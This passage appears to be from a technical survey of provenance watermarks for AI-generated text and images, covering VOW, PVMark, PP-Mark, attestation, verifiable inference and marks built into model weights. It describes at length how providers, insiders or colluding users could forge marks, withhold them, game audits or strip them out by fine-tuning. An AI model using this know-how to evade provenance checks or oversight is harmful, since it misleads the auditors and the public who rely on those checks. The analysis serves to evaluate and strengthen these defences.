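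The security proof only partly limits forgery by key holders. It shows that someone with a medical detection key can't create a marked text about sport, but it doesn't cover texts about medicine, and she can forge those because the same key is used to detect and create medical marks. An area chair could therefore forge a mark in her own field, and the provider, who holds the master key, could forge one in any field.

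Delegation also makes it harder to identify a forger. If ten organisations hold medical detection keys, a forged medical mark could have come from any of them or from the provider. Sharing the public key for a signed watermark does not increase the number of possible forgers.

### When a signature incriminates the provider

| Design | Who can make a mark on chosen content | What remains after the provider forges for a user |
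|---|---|---|
| Signed watermark | Holder of the signing key, apart from outsiders who reuse a genuine opening | A signature that anyone can check |
| Robust signature | Holder of the signing key | The same, and the version that the provider marked |
| Provider's own ledger | No mark needed, only an entry by the provider | An entry that the provider wrote |
| Tripwire-WM | Holder of the watermark key and the fingerprint network | A valid mark that only authorised checkers can read |
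| Attribute-based keys | Provider, and each key holder within its subject | A valid mark with several possible sources |

Song and Shahabi describe an unforgeable watermark as strong, "non-repudiable" evidence of origin, meaning the signer can't plausibly deny it. A provider can't take back a signature that others have already verified, but with a secret-key watermark it could change what its detection service reports.

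Because a signature identifies the provider, a provider is less likely to sign text that would damage it. If it signed a user's libellous text, it would be putting its own name to the libel. But an employee who wants to embarrass the provider has a reason to sign such text, and the signature wouldn't identify the employee. To find the employee, investigators would need a reliable record of who used the signing key and when.

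A signature deters much less when the provider doesn't mind being named. For example, a politician might want to dismiss an authentic leaked memo as machine-written, and a friendly provider might agree to help. The provider can't put a signature into the memo because the wording is fixed, but it can sign a close paraphrase, which the politician's supporters then present as the original. Anyone can verify that the signature is valid, which makes the lie more convincing. The signature becomes evidence against the provider only if someone independently proves that the memo came first, for example with mail server records.

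Even then, the provider can say that somebody stole the key, because a signature shows that the signer had access to the key but not who they were. This claim is hard to disprove if many employees could copy the key. It is easier to doubt if the key is stored in hardware designed never to release it, or if the provider reported no theft until someone accused it and then kept using the same key.

A provider that claims its key was stolen casts doubt on everything signed with that key, including genuine output. It would have to replace the key, and other people would need trustworthy dates to decide which older signatures to believe. For a company whose customers rely on its signatures, this may be worse than admitting to one forgery. A company that marks its output only because the law requires it would lose little by claiming theft, and would have a reason to guard the key badly so that the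 claim remained believable. Holding providers responsible for everything signed before they report a theft would remove that incentive.

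## VOW: a detection service that may lie

A provider that signs its output leaves evidence that other people can check. Most watermarks use a secret key instead, and the company that marks the text also runs the detection service, so its word is often the only evidence. The provider can protect a user by denying that a text carries the mark, or harm a user by reporting a mark that isn't there.

A false answer from the detection service can help a user even after the text is public. Suppose a consultant has published a report that a chatbot wrote, with the mark intact. The consultant can't remove the mark from copies already in circulation, but a friend at the detection service can still say the report is unmarked. An inspection of how the provider generates text would find nothing wrong, because the provider did mark the report.

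VOW is designed to make such lies fail. Luan and colleagues wanted an organisation to be able to check documents it already holds without showing them to the detection service or trusting its answer. An earlier version of their paper focused on customers who pay for a premium model and suspect the provider of serving a cheaper one. A provider that does this also has a reason to lie about the watermark.

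### How an auditor checks a text without showing it

VOW is a green-list watermark that uses a verifiable oblivious pseudorandom function to decide which tokens are green. "Oblivious" means that the key holder can compute the function on an input that someone else keeps hidden. That person learns the result but not the key, and the key holder learns neither the input nor the result. "Verifiable" means that the key holder also proves it used the key that matches its public key. *RFC 9497*, a 2023 technical specification by Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, defines the version that VOW uses.

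An audit works as follows:

1. Before using the watermark, the provider generates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes a signed setup record containing the public key and the exact detection rule.
2. The auditor breaks the text into context-token pairs, each consisting of a token and the two tokens before it. She drops duplicates, blinds each remaining pair with a fresh random number and sends the blinded values to the detection service.
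3. The service applies the secret key to each blinded value and returns the results.
4. The service also sends one short proof that it used the key from the setup record for every value.
5. The auditor checks the proof, removes the blinding and obtains a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. A pair is green if its number is below γ, which is 0.5 in VOW's standard settings. She counts the green pairs and runs the statistical test herself.

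This small example of blinding uses only remainders after division by 23. Suppose a pair corresponds to the number 4 and the secret key is 3. The auditor picks 5 as her random number and sends 4⁵, which leaves 12. The service returns 12³, which leaves 3. The auditor removes the blinding by raising 3 to the ninth power, which leaves 18. Applying the key directly to the unblinded input gives the same result, since 4³ also leaves 18. The ninth power undoes the fifth because powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps here, and 5 × 9 is one more than a multiple of 11. The service received only the 12, which could have come from a different pair with a different random number. Real systems use numbers with more than 70 digits, so nobody can work out the key by trial and error.

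The proof in step 4 is 64 bytes, however long the text is. As Davidson and colleagues describe, the service combines all the blinded values into one, using weights computed from a hash of the values and its answers. It combines the answers using the same weights, then proves that the secret key links the two totals. Since the weights depend on the answers, the service can't feasibly choose wrong answers whose errors cancel out. If any answer is wrong, the proof fails and the auditor rejects the whole batch, although she can't tell which answer was wrong.

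The test in step 5 compares the number of green pairs, g, with what chance would produce among n distinct pairs:

p-value = Pr[ Binomial(n, γ) ≥ g ]

With 200 pairs and γ = 0.5, an unmarked text has about 100 green pairs. The auditor needs at least 131 to declare a text marked at a nominal false positive rate of 0.00001.

The original green-list scheme uses the key to sort the whole vocabulary, which would take a lot of computation on hidden inputs. VOW computes each token's colour separately, so the auditor needs only one result per pair. This could slow generation, because the provider might have to compute colours for all 152,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary at every step. Luan and colleagues avoid this by having the model draw a token before checking its colour. The provider always keeps a green token and keeps a red one about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise the model draws again.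 This takes about two draws on average and gives exactly the same probabilities as adjusting the whole vocabulary.

### What VOW guarantees

The first guarantee is input privacy. If two texts contain the same number of distinct pairs, the blinded values reveal practically nothing about which one the auditor is checking, even to a service with unlimited computing power. The service learns the number of pairs, and it may see which account sent the request and when.

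Detection soundness means that, if the underlying proof system is secure, the service has only a negligible chance of getting the auditor to accept an incorrect result for her text and the setup record. The service can still refuse to answer, but because it can't read the text, it can't refuse only when the content looks incriminating, unless the auditor's identity or the timing reveals the text.

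VOW also provides transferable evidence. The auditor keeps the blinded values, the answers, the proof and her random numbers. A judge can use these, together with the text and the setup record, to repeat the calculation without the secret key or the provider's help, though this means the judge has to see the text. The provider therefore can't confirm a mark and later successfully deny having done so.

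The setup record also prevents a dishonest provider from searching for a key that happens to flag a particular article, as long as the article was written after the provider published the record. The auditor's choices need limits too. If she tests a text against ten setup records and reports only the one that matches, the false positive rate rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If she submits only a short excerpt, the detector is more likely to miss the watermark. Luan and colleagues therefore say that the audit policy must fix the text and the setup record before testing starts.

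### How well it works

In tests on one million unmarked texts, VOW produced six false positives, compared with the ten expected at the nominal rate of 0.00001. One of the older green-list variants produced 136 at the same setting. VOW detected 93.6 per cent of marked texts with 100 tokens and 99.4 per cent of those with 200. These texts came from a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

VOW's watermark lowered the model's accuracy from 81.1 to 78.0 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and from 54.9 to 50.0 per cent on a set of programming tasks. The signed watermark of Fairoze and colleagues, which anyone can check without a detection service, reduced the same model to 1.4 per cent in mathematics and zero in programming. This difference is a strong reason to prefer VOW for short or exacting tasks, even though the provider must take part in every audit. Auditing 500 tokens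 took only 62 milliseconds of computing time, but the data exchanged came to about 13.5 times the size of the text.

Paraphrasing usually defeats the watermark. Luan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase marked texts, and VOW detected fewer than a tenth of the results, even with the false positive rate relaxed to 1 per cent. A user who doesn't mind having a text reworded therefore has little need for help from the detection service. VOW did much better when the researchers replaced 30 per cent of the eligible words with synonyms, detecting more than 85 per cent of texts that were long enough.

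### PVMark, for texts that are already public

*PVMark* addresses the same problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The key holder first publishes a commitment to its secret key, in practice a hash of the key. When someone questions a text, the key holder counts the green tokens and proves that the count follows from the text and the committed key. The verifier can then calculate the score without learning the key or which tokens are green. The commitment prevents the key holder from disowning a harmful text by running the detector with a different key.

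The text is a public input to this proof, so both the key holder and the verifier see it. This doesn't matter in a court case where the text is already in evidence, but a user can't have a confidential contract checked without showing it to the provider. The provider can also read the text before deciding whether to cooperate.

*PVMark*'s proofs take much longer to produce than VOW's. For 2,000 tokens, preparing a proof took about 30 seconds for the green-list watermark and about 175 seconds for SynthID-Text, the type of watermark that Gemini and Claude use. Checking one took less than two seconds. VOW doesn't support SynthID-Text, so *PVMark* is closer to what large providers would need. They would still have to change how they mark text, because the proofs only work if the provider adds the mark with a different hash function from the original scheme's. The proofs wouldn't work for text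 marked before the change.

### When the provider helps the user earlier

Both designs prevent a provider from giving a false answer about a text, but a provider that wants to help a user can still make the true answer misleading.

Suppose a provider switches off the watermark for a student. Her teacher audits her essay with VOW and gets a negative result with a valid proof. The result is correct, since the essay carries no mark. The student could attach the audit record to her essay, and anyone who checked it would find it valid. The provider could also mark her essay with a second, unpublished key. An audit under the published key would still be negative and correct.

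Forgery works in the same way. If the provider uses its secret key to mark another model's output, the audit correctly finds the mark.

Both are failures of faithful marking, which VOW assumes. The earlier version of the paper states this assumption explicitly, treating the provider as honest when it marks text and possibly malicious when it answers queries. It argues that a provider has to mark text correctly to run a provenance service at all. That is a good reason to expect the provider to mark most of its output, but leaving the mark off for one customer wouldn't noticeably harm the service.

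VOW still makes cooperation harder, because the consultant's friend at the detection service can no longer hide the mark on the published report. Someone would have had to help before or during generation, which requires a different kind of access and some foresight.

Luan and colleagues warn that someone without the key can use the detection service's answers to assemble text that tests positive, even though the provider's system never generated it. In their experiment, which assumed extensive access to the service, all 1,000 texts produced this way tested positive. With the older green-list detectors they tested, at least 90 per cent of such texts did. VOW hides the content of queries from the service, which might otherwise notice a suspicious series of related texts. The service could still limit the number of queries from each account.

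A provider could lift this limit for a friend who wanted to forge its mark. The key would never leave the company, and the provider could later blame the forgery on an outsider abusing the service.

### Checking faithful marking by sampling

How much the sampling check proposed by Luan and colleagues can reveal depends on how many outputs go unmarked. If a share p of the outputs covered by the provider's marking policy goes unmarked and an auditor draws n outputs independently, the chance that she misses every unmarked one is

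(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share left unmarked | Chance that 100 samples miss them all | Chance that 1,000 samples miss them all | Samples needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | About 3 million |

Sampling is therefore good at exposing a provider that has quietly stopped marking a large part of its output, perhaps to save computing time or improve quality.

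The table's figures are for a detector that recognises every marked text, but VOW misses about 0.6 per cent of marked texts at 200 tokens. An auditor who tests 1,000 such outputs from an honest provider should expect about six negative results. If the provider leaves 1 per cent unmarked, she should expect about 16, which is usually enough to tell the difference. If it leaves 0.1 per cent unmarked, she should expect about seven. To distinguish that provider from an honest one with 95 per cent reliability in both directions, she would need roughly 70,000 outputs rather than 2,995, even if she knew the detector's miss rate exactly. She would need fewer if the outputs were longer, because the detector misses fewer long texts, and more if their wording were nearly fixed.

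An exemption for a single user is much harder to find. The formula applies only if the auditor samples from all the outputs the policy covers. If she collects answers through her own accounts, and the provider marks everything it sends to those accounts, p is zero for her sample and she will miss the exemption however many answers she tests.

Sampling answers from every account would barely improve the chances of finding the unmarked ones. Suppose the provider produces a billion answers a month and leaves the mark off 1,000 of them, all for the same person. A random sample of 70,000 answers would have a 93 per cent chance of containing none of those 1,000. If it did contain one, its negative result would be hard to distinguish from those of the roughly 420 marked answers that the detector had missed.

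The auditor would also need a complete list of outputs to sample from, and a provider hiding an exemption could leave the exempt user's account off the list. The auditor could instead ask every user for a few answers to test. But the provider can leave the watermark on except when the favoured user asks for it to be off, so that user could hand over marked answers.

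## PP-Mark: proving that the mark was embedded

VOW and *PVMark* let outsiders check a detection result, but neither shows whether the provider marked the output. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) addresses this earlier step for images. The provider attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an image to show that it computed the mark correctly, and anyone can check the proof without the provider's secret key.

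The design separates two threats. The first is an outside forger, who sees the pictures and everything the provider publishes but doesn't have the key. The second, which Ko and Kim call producer non-compliance, is the provider, or whoever signs its metadata, leaving the mark out.

### From prompt to receipt

PP-Mark works with image models that turn random noise into a picture:

1. The provider hashes the prompt, the random seed, the model's name and the picture's dimensions. It then hashes the result together with its secret key, k. This gives a public value b, called the binding, which changes completely if any ingredient changes.
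2. The provider expands b into a string of bits and uses them to set the starting noise. For each position it computes an ordinary-looking random number from b, adds 4 if the position's bit is 1 or subtracts 4 if it is 0, and divides by √17 to restore the usual spread.
3. The provider records the noise value and the bit at 1,000 positions, which also follow from b. It combines these records into a single published hash, so it can't change any of them later.
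4. The model generates the picture and the provider hashes its pixels. This hash, together with the published one, determines which 32 of the 1,000 records the proof will examine. The provider then issues the receipt, which proves that it knows a key that gives b and that those 32 records follow correctly from b. The key and the records stay secret.
5. A verifier runs the image model backwards to estimate the starting noise, calculates a score, and checks the receipt against the picture's hash. The picture passes only if both checks succeed.

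The score measures how well the recovered noise matches the pattern that b predicts:

score = |Σ zᵢ · sᵢ| / √1000

Here zᵢ is the recovered noise at position i, and sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the bit. In an unmarked picture, matches and mismatches mostly cancel out. About 1 per cent of unmarked pictures score above the threshold of 2.47. In a test on 100 marked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the average score was 25.7 and the lowest was 17.4.

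The score survives ordinary processing, and still identified 94 per cent of marked pictures after heavy JPEG compression, but the receipt fails if even one pixel changes. Ko and Kim therefore suggest using the score alone for routine screening, and both checks where the original file is available, for example as evidence in court.

### What the receipt adds to a signature

A provider could sign a statement that it marked the picture instead of proving it. To find out what the proof adds, Ko and Kim tried two attacks on 100 images. Both attackers had the key that signs the picture's metadata, but not the binding key k. One signed ordinary metadata for an unmarked picture. The other also tried 10,000 random bindings per picture, looking for one that happened to match.

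| What the verifier checks | Unmarked pictures accepted | Forged bindings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | 100% | 100% |
| Signed metadata and score | 0% | 100% |
| PP-Mark's score, with the binding fixed by k | 0% | 0% |
| PP-Mark's score and receipt | 0% | 0% |

A signature proves only that the signer made a claim. Checking the score as well exposes a picture with no mark, but a random binding still matches an unmarked picture about 0.7 per cent of the time. About 70 of the 10,000 attempts should therefore succeed. The best attempts scored 3.88 on average, well above the threshold.

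In a related test, an authorised signer signed the hashes of 100 unmarked pictures, and all 100 signatures were valid. Ko and Kim acknowledge that if people trust the signer, a signature is a simpler and sufficient way to show that nobody has altered a file. The receipt is for cases where people don't trust the signer.

### The spot check and its price

The receipt covers only 32 of the 1,000 records because checking all of them would take longer. If q records are wrong, the chance that the spot check misses every one is

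C(1000 − q, 32) / C(1000, 32)

where C(n, 32) is the number of ways to choose 32 items from n. With 125 wrong records the chance is about 1.3 per cent. With only ten it is about 72 per cent, so the spot check does little against small deviations.

The calculation assumes that the picture and the records are final before anyone knows which records the proof will examine. As Ko and Kim point out, deriving the selection from the picture's hash doesn't guarantee this, because a cheat could prepare several versions and submit one that passes. With a 1.3 per cent chance per version, the cheat would need about 77 versions on average.

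Issuing a receipt takes an estimated 17.0 seconds, compared with 0.89 seconds for embedding the mark, and each receipt is 2.81 MB. A service that made a million pictures a day would need about 200 machines running continuously to issue receipts for all of them, and would produce 2.8 terabytes of receipts a day. Other proof systems produce much smaller receipts but take longer. One that Ko and Kim tried produced a receipt of 1,499 bytes but took more than seven minutes.

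### When the provider holds the key

A table in the paper lists "generator fraud (no embedding)" among the threats that the full check covers. But the security theorem doesn't cover fraud by the provider, because it assumes an adversary who doesn't know the key k, which the provider always knows.

The difference matters because the receipt's proof shows that the records follow from b but doesn't re-run the image model, and it includes the picture only as a hash. A provider can therefore compute correct records from b without generating a picture from them, then issue a valid receipt for a different picture. The spot check can't detect this because none of the records are wrong.

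The score then has to catch the fraud, and Ko and Kim's results suggest that it often wouldn't. They gave outside attackers full access to the detector and let them change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. Of the altered pictures, 76 per cent passed the score check on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 11 per cent on the larger SDXL. The full check rejected them all, but only because the attackers couldn't issue receipts, as a provider can. A provider can also generate as many genuine bindings as it likes by changing the seed, and look for one that suits the picture. Ko and Kim didn't test an attacker who had k.

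The theorem also requires the verifier to know in advance which b to expect. The receipt proves that its maker knows some key that gives b, but the proof doesn't tie that key to a particular provider. If the verifier takes b from the metadata, someone who controls the signing key could apparently make up their own binding key and issue a receipt that passes. The zeros in the ablation's last row therefore seem to depend on the verifier getting b from somewhere else. *PVMark* has its key holder publish a commitment to the secret key beforehand, and doing the same here would stop a rogue signer, though not the provider.

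PP-Mark is still useful against a provider that carelessly skips the mark, or against an employee who can sign metadata but can't use k. A company could make the second case more common by giving the signing key and k to different departments. The non-collusion assumption would then apply within the company, between the department that signs and the department that marks.

Anyone who obtains k can issue valid receipts in the provider's name, so an appendix on key compromise recommends replacing keys regularly and listing stolen ones publicly. Verifiers can then reject receipts from the affected period. This works for theft because the victim wants to report it, but a provider helping a user won't report anything. If somebody later exposes the forgery, the provider can claim its key was stolen, just as a provider that signs its output can.

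If the key holder cooperates with a user who wants a forgery, the receipt adds little beyond a record that somebody with the key vouched for the picture. If the user wants an unmarked picture, the provider doesn't issue a receipt.

### Hardware that reports which program it ran

PP-Mark's proof covers the mark but not the generation of the picture. Running the whole process in a trusted execution environment can cover both with comparatively little overhead. This is a protected area of a computer, designed so that even the computer's operator cannot inspect or alter it. When a program starts there, the hardware records a hash of the program's code. The hardware can later sign an attestation, a statement that combines this hash with a hash of the program's input and output.

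In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation to detect a developer who advertises a safety filter but doesn't run it, much as a provider might skip its mark. The filter's code is public, so users can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. In simulated attacks, verification detected every modified filter, altered attestation and altered answer. The protected environment made responses about 34 per cent slower on average and required a rented machine that cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

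The same method could show that marking code ran, but the environment would have to create the watermark key itself and never release it, or the provider could use a copy elsewhere. The public code would also have to lack any setting that turns the mark off. Finally, the model would have to run inside the environment. Jin and colleagues ran the filter in the protected environment but called an outside model, which would leave a loophole for a text watermark. An outside model could generate the whole text first, then give the marking code only one possible token at each step. The code would run exactly as published but leave no mark, because it would have no choice of tokens to influence.

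Jin and colleagues similarly warn that an attestation proves that the filter ran, not that the answer is safe. One of their filters caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. The design in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) has the same kind of limit. It ties a result to the state of a machine but doesn't cover how the model generated each token.

Attestation also replaces trust in the provider with trust in whoever built or runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues trusted Amazon, whose cloud they used, to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence also depends on trust in the hardware vendor. The non-collusion assumption is that this company won't help the provider cheat. That is plausible when a small developer rents machines from a large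 cloud business, but harder to accept when the two are the same company, as they would be if Google ran Gemini in its own cloud and attested to the result.

A provider may also be able to break the hardware's protections without anyone's help. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. A provider that did this could sign attestations for programs it never ran. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that the H100's confidential mode is meant to resist, but a provider that owns its machines has unlimited physical access to them.

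### Proving the whole computation

Verifiable inference avoids this dependence on hardware by proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. Until recently it was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed 803 seconds for one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick, an open 400-billion-parameter model, is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The proof keeps the model's weights secret.

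However, FlashProve can't show that a text carries a watermark. It assumes that the model makes no random choices, but a text watermark works by steering those choices. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists this among the limits that Anthropic acknowledges, along with the maximum length of 1,024 tokens.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does prove that the random choices were made correctly. It replaces the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so that the same inputs always give the same answer. It computes every random draw from a seed, which is a hash of the prompt, the settings, a commitment to the weights and a random number supplied by the client. On one GPU, it proved the generation of 4,096 tokens by a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents.

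Sable covers the sampling, but to prove a watermark as well, it would need a sampling rule that used a secret watermark key, and its proofs aren't designed to keep secrets. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights, so Sable is only suitable for models whose weights are already public, and users can run those themselves without a watermark. FlashProve hides the secrets but doesn't cover the sampling. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to do both for closed commercial models, but it is a single-author preprint, and part of the argument that its main method reveals nothing is still missing. Its reported proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

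Sable's threat model also depends on the client being honest. Solberg assumes that the server is the adversary and that the client picks a fresh random number for each request. A server acting alone could refuse requests until it received a number that led to a favourable answer, and the proposed defence is for clients to count refusals. A client working with the server wouldn't count them. Together they could try as many numbers as they wanted and keep the answer they preferred, which would still have a valid proof.

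### Randomness from a third party

If a third party supplied the random number, a cooperating user could not choose it. The third party could also fix the weakness in PP-Mark's spot check by choosing the 32 records after the provider has committed itself. Other systems already work in this order. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the audit positions depend on random values that don't exist until the participants have posted their commitments. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the intermediate results of a language model's computation and can then let an outside challenge decide which parts to prove.

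The third party must not cooperate with the provider. If it revealed its choice early, the provider could prepare 32 correct records and ignore the rest. Several organisations could share the job by each contributing a random number. The combination would stay unpredictable as long as one of them kept its number secret until the provider had committed.

A third party could go further and supply a random value for every binding, which would stop the provider from picking seeds freely. But the provider could still request values for many pictures and use only the one it wanted. If 0.7 per cent of bindings match a given unmarked picture, it would need about 140 requests on average. The third party would therefore have to keep a list of the values it issued and ask how each was used. That still wouldn't stop the provider from adjusting the picture to fit the binding, as the attackers with full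 access to the detector did.

### Output that arrives without a receipt

PP-Mark, attestation and verifiable inference can all prove that a mark is present, but only for output the provider chooses to prove. The provider can run the same model on another machine and give a user the unmarked result without any proof. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, describes generation-time marks as strong positive evidence within a participating ecosystem, but says that outside it a missing mark is inconclusive. A missing receipt is also inconclusive. Ko and Kim say that a picture separated from its receipt becomes unverified, and nothing distinguishes it from a picture that never had one.

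Verifiers could respond by rejecting everything without a receipt. Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives 950 photographs, 40 AI images with valid receipts and 10 unmarked AI images from a provider that cooperates with its users. The rule would stop the 10 unmarked images, but it would also stop all 950 photographs, because a photograph has no prompt, seed or generator to issue a receipt. Only the 40 AI images with receipts would be accepted. Those would be rejected too if a website had compressed them on upload, since PP-Mark's receipts are valid only for the exact original pixels.

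To let photographs through, the desk could also accept pictures signed by the camera that took them. It would still exclude old photographs, those from cameras that don't sign, and many cropped or brightened ones. The colluding user could also get a generated picture accepted by photographing it on a screen with a signing camera. And the desk would have to assume that camera makers don't help people sign pictures that their cameras never took.

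Requiring receipts is more reasonable where everything is supposed to be AI-generated, such as a section of an image library reserved for AI art. But someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph wouldn't submit it there.

Recognising the model without relying on a mark would avoid the problem of missing receipts. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) does this using traces that image models unintentionally leave in their output. A verifier collects pictures from a model, secretly chooses some pixel positions, and trains a neural network to predict the pixels there from the whole picture. The network makes smaller errors on pictures from the model it was trained on. On images of faces, the method picked the right model out of 12 in 99.17 per cent of cases. Attackers who knew the method but not the secret positions succeeded in at most about 1 per cent of attempts. The method doesn't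 need the provider's cooperation, so the provider can't defeat it just by switching off a watermark.

Yao and Juarez assume that the secret doesn't leak and that attackers can't test pictures on the verifier's detector, so the verifier must not help either the provider or the user. When the detector identifies a source, it always picks one of the models it knows, even if the picture is a photograph. A separate test, which checks whether a picture matches one claimed model, is better suited to photographs. Yao and Juarez designed it to catch providers that replace an audited model with a cheaper, closely related one, and it was very good at telling such versions apart. But a provider that wanted to help a user could exploit this precision by generating the picture with a slightly different version of its model that no verifier had seen. The test would probably report, correctly, that the audited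 model hadn't made the picture.

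## Marks placed by the developer when the deployer and the user cooperate

A provider that runs its own model can produce any answer with or without a mark. A deployer loses that choice if the developer builds the mark into the model's weights, keeps the key and the unmarked version, and hands over only the marked weights. Even if the deployer and the user then share everything they have, including settings and logs, they still lack an unmarked version of the model.

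Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is both its deployer and its user, so the two cooperate completely. Marks that steer the choice of each token during sampling fail in this case because, as Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, the person running the model can rewrite the sampling code and get unmarked output with no loss of quality. The developer therefore has to change the weights themselves so that they favour the marked tokens.

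### A mark in the model's last layer

The last layer of a language model can add a fixed number, called a bias, to the score of each token in the vocabulary. Christ and colleagues put their mark there:

1. The developer draws a random number Δ for every token, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers is the key.
2. The developer adds each number to its token's bias and releases the model.
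3. To check a text, the detector adds up the Δ values of all the distinct tokens in it. To check a suspect model, it compares the change in the biases with the key.

In unmarked text, the positive and negative values mostly cancel out. Marked text contains more tokens whose bias went up. If every token were equally plausible, the average Δ per token in a marked text would be ε². With ε = 0.5, a marked text with 100 distinct tokens would score about 25, while an unmarked one would score 0, give or take 5. Real marked text scores lower because the model has less choice of tokens. In tests on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the detector caught at least 80 per cent of marked responses of about 300 tokens when ε was 0.5 or more, at false positive rates of 1 and 5 per cent.

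No proof can cover an attacker who can train an equally good model from scratch, so the theorem assumes the attacker has limited knowledge of the clean model. After seeing the marked biases, the attacker's best guess for each clean bias is assumed to be the marked bias itself, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation ε. The attacker therefore knows roughly how far away the clean model is, but not in which direction.

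The direction matters because there are so many biases. If the vocabulary has n tokens, the biases are a point in n-dimensional space, and marking moves that point by about ε√n. An attacker who knew the direction could undo the mark with a step of similar length. When an attacker steps in a random direction, only about 1/√n of the step's length counts towards removal. Christ and colleagues prove that a successful attacker ends up at a distance from the clean model of at least the order of

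εn / √(log n)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, removing the mark requires moving the biases about 57 times as far as the developer moved them to add it, ignoring constant factors. Lost quality is measured as distance from the clean model, so removing the mark should do far more damage than adding it.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge can easily fail. Many language models have no biases in the last layer, which is the same as having biases of zero. If a developer marked such a model by adding biases there, a deployer who knew the original architecture could delete them and recover the clean model. A clean version that the developer had published earlier would be just as useful to the deployer.

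The proof for text detection also covers only attackers who change the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue that other successful attacks could be turned into attacks of this kind, but they leave the formal extension to future work. The guarantee is weak for short texts even when its assumptions hold. The bound on missed detections is e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3 and 100 distinct tokens, the bound is 44 per cent of marked texts, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100 distinct tokens.

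The experiments simulated an attacker who adds more random noise to the biases. With noise as strong as the mark, detection on the larger OPT-6.7B stayed above 80 per cent for ε of 0.6 or more. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, another language model rated the text's quality at zero out of 100, down from about 60 for the unmarked model, and the detector still detected at least half the responses. This supports the theorem, but a deployer who wants to keep a model useful would more likely retrain it than add noise.

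### A version based on a hard statistical problem

Abdalla and Vershynin (2025), two mathematicians at UC Irvine, object that some of these assumptions are hard to verify. One is that the model spreads its probability fairly evenly over the plausible tokens. In *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, they draw new noise for every token of the text instead of fixing it once. They first choose k secret tokens from a vocabulary of d. At each position, the scheme changes the scores by

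Δ = G + εμ or Δ = G − εμ, with equal probability

where G is fresh normal noise of standard deviation ε, and μ is 1/√k for the secret tokens and 0 for the rest. The values of G form the key. With k = 50, the extra shift for a secret token is only a seventh of the standard deviation of the noise.

The attacker may know the marked probabilities and change anything about the model, but does not have the key. Abdalla and Vershynin argue that the attacker would have to learn μ to remove the mark. If a conjecture about finding hidden patterns in graphs is true and k is far below √d, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this noise from ordinary normal noise using fewer than about k² samples.

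With k = 50, the guarantee covers roughly 2,500 samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and a deployer generates far more tokens than that. Fixed weights also can't supply fresh secret noise at every position, so somebody has to run that step, and if the deployer runs it, the deployer can skip it. The hardness result concerns learning the secret, but a cooperating deployer may only need to control the software.

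### How marks in the weights survive ordinary changes

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) defines durability as a watermark's ability to survive changes to the model, rather than edits to its text. The paper tests four kinds of change. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, pruning removes some of them, merging combines the weights of several models, and fine-tuning continues the training on new data. People make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, so a deployer who removes a mark this way can offer an innocent explanation.

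*OpenStamp* (2026) describes a mark in the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. The change to the matrix contains a fixed set of green lists, and the state at each position determines the weight of each list. To check a text, the developer computes each token's probability under the marked model and the unmarked one, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios of the two probabilities.

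In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) tested this mark on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using 64-token passages. In *WoE Wrote It?*, Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) tested their own mark for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The mark is placed in selected experts. They compared it with GaussMark, another mark in the weights, and with a green-list watermark that they had trained a model to imitate.

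| Change to the model | Mark | Marked texts still detected, two models |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization or 30% pruning | OpenStamp | 85.6–94.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 500 steps | OpenStamp | 28.8% and 11.6% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | WoE | 60.4% and 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | GaussMark | 38.5% and 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | Imitated green list | 17.2% and 18.6% |

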